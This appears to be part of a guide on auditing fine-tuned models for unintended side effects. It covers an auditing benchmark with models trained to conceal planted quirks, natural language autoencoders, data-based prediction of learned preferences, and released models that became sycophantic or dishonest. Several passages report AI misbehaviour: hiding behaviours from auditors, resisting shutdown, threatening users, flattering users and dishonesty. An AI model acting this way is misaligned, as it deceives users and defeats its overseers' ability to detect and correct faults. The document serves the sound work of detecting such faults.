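The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. With a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, it succeeded 51.6% to 58.0% of the time, depending on how the prompts were used. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by about 4 points on those trained most strongly against admitting their behaviour.

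Behaviours were easiest to find in models that had learned them from documents describing them. They were harder to find in models that had learned them from conversations written by another model, which is closer to ordinary distillation. For the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. An accidental side effect may be easier to find than these figures suggest, because nobody has trained the model to hide it. But it may also be weaker than a behaviour that someone planted on purpose.

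The benchmark's models also kept the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent could find a real problem and still be marked wrong. Some tools produced false leads. One that pushed a model's activations towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have. A developer should check whether the original model behaves the same way before attributing a fault to the training, and should not treat a model's report of its own faults as proof.

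### How Anthropic traced a language switch to its training data

Examining a model's internals was more useful when Anthropic already had an unexpected behavior to explain. Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the company found the probable cause before release.

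A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first receives the target model's activations at one token, h, and writes a short description, V(h). The second receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the activations, which gives R(V(h)). Training reduces the average error:

loss = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description that captures more of what the activations encode should allow a better reconstruction. The formula does not require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and also added a penalty to keep the text from changing too much.

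In one English message that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then examined five conversations, each with a switch into a different language. In all five, the descriptions named the answer's language well before the answer began and seldom mentioned other foreign languages.

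The model seemed to have inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user's native language was not English. This suggested that someone might have translated prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the original language from any traces of it left in the English. The researchers searched the training data and found pairs like this.

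The match is good evidence for the explanation, but five conversations are a small sample, all chosen because the model had switched. Retraining without the faulty pairs would test the cause more directly.

Any translated dataset could contain the same fault, whether people or models wrote the answers. The phone company can look for it by running a language identifier on each prompt and its answer, then reading the pairs whose languages don't match. Some mismatches will be legitimate, such as when an English prompt asks for a reply in Spanish. This check takes far less work than interpreting activations, and the company can do it before training.

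Natural language autoencoders also produce false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one's output included a specific source that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more often right than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and test them by other means. Here, they changed a word and searched the data.

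The method also takes a lot of compute. Training one for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial training on summaries. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A small company would probably do better to start with the data.

### Predicting side effects from the training data

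If side effects come from the data, it might be possible to predict them without training the model. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) tested this idea on datasets that looked harmless but gave a model a particular preference, such as naming Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the examples.

Their method runs the untrained model over the examples and averages its activations at the last token of each. It then adds this average, m, to the model's activations a while the model answers test questions:

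new activations = a + α · m

The number α sets the strength of the push. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training, % | Predicted, % | After training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but badly underestimates the effect, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Even these results overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried several values of α and reported the best, while someone making a real prediction would not know which value to choose. The method took about 450 seconds for each of two datasets, compared with 1,708 and 2,519 seconds for training. When training takes less than an hour, it is usually better to train the model and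 test it.

The other approach is to read the data and guess its effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues measured how well people and models do this. They used automated search to build 6,575 datasets, most of about 150 examples, that each made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting distressed. Many of the datasets looked like ordinary training data. One consisted of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

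Twenty-one machine learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose which of the eight listed behaviours each one caused. Many datasets caused more than one, so any behaviour that a dataset caused counted as correct. The participants were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best language model, a version of GPT-5.6, was right 86% of the time. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted, the participants scored 21%, the model 57% and random guessing 12.5%.

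About 67% of the datasets in the study increased resistance to shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the participants did. The model usually gave the same answer when it missed the intended behaviour, which partly explains its 86% score. The stricter figure of 57% is better evidence that the model could learn something from the data.

The task was harder than ordinary auditing in that the search favoured datasets whose effects were difficult to predict, but easier in that it supplied a list of eight possible answers, which a developer would not have. A developer could still usefully ask a strong model to read a sample of the training data and name likely side effects, then test for each one. The model's answers can suggest tests that nobody had thought of, but they are not accurate enough to rule anything out.

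Many of these effects also carried over to other models. The researchers built every dataset using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets also increased the behaviour in all five of the other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. A developer could therefore train a small model on the data first and run the automated comparison on it. The result would not be conclusive, because the more surprising effects carried over less often, and some did not appear when the researchers repeated the training.

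### Faults that reached users

Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made it more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model, and used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

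According to OpenAI's account, published that May, the standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. The release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. It has since said that such concerns can block a release even when the measurements look good. An automated comparison might have turned the testers' impression into a specific claim that OpenAI could measure, but only if the prompts included requests for advice or approval.

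In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's models saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. In a postmortem that September, the company traced the problem to a configuration error on some of its servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Fine-tuning can cause similar language switching, but here the models' weights had not changed, so searching the training data would not have explained the fault.

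Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality that users were reporting, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users saw problems. Anthropic later added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The phone company could run a similar script on live replies. If stray characters appear, it could send the same prompts to the original model on the same servers before looking for a cause in the training data.
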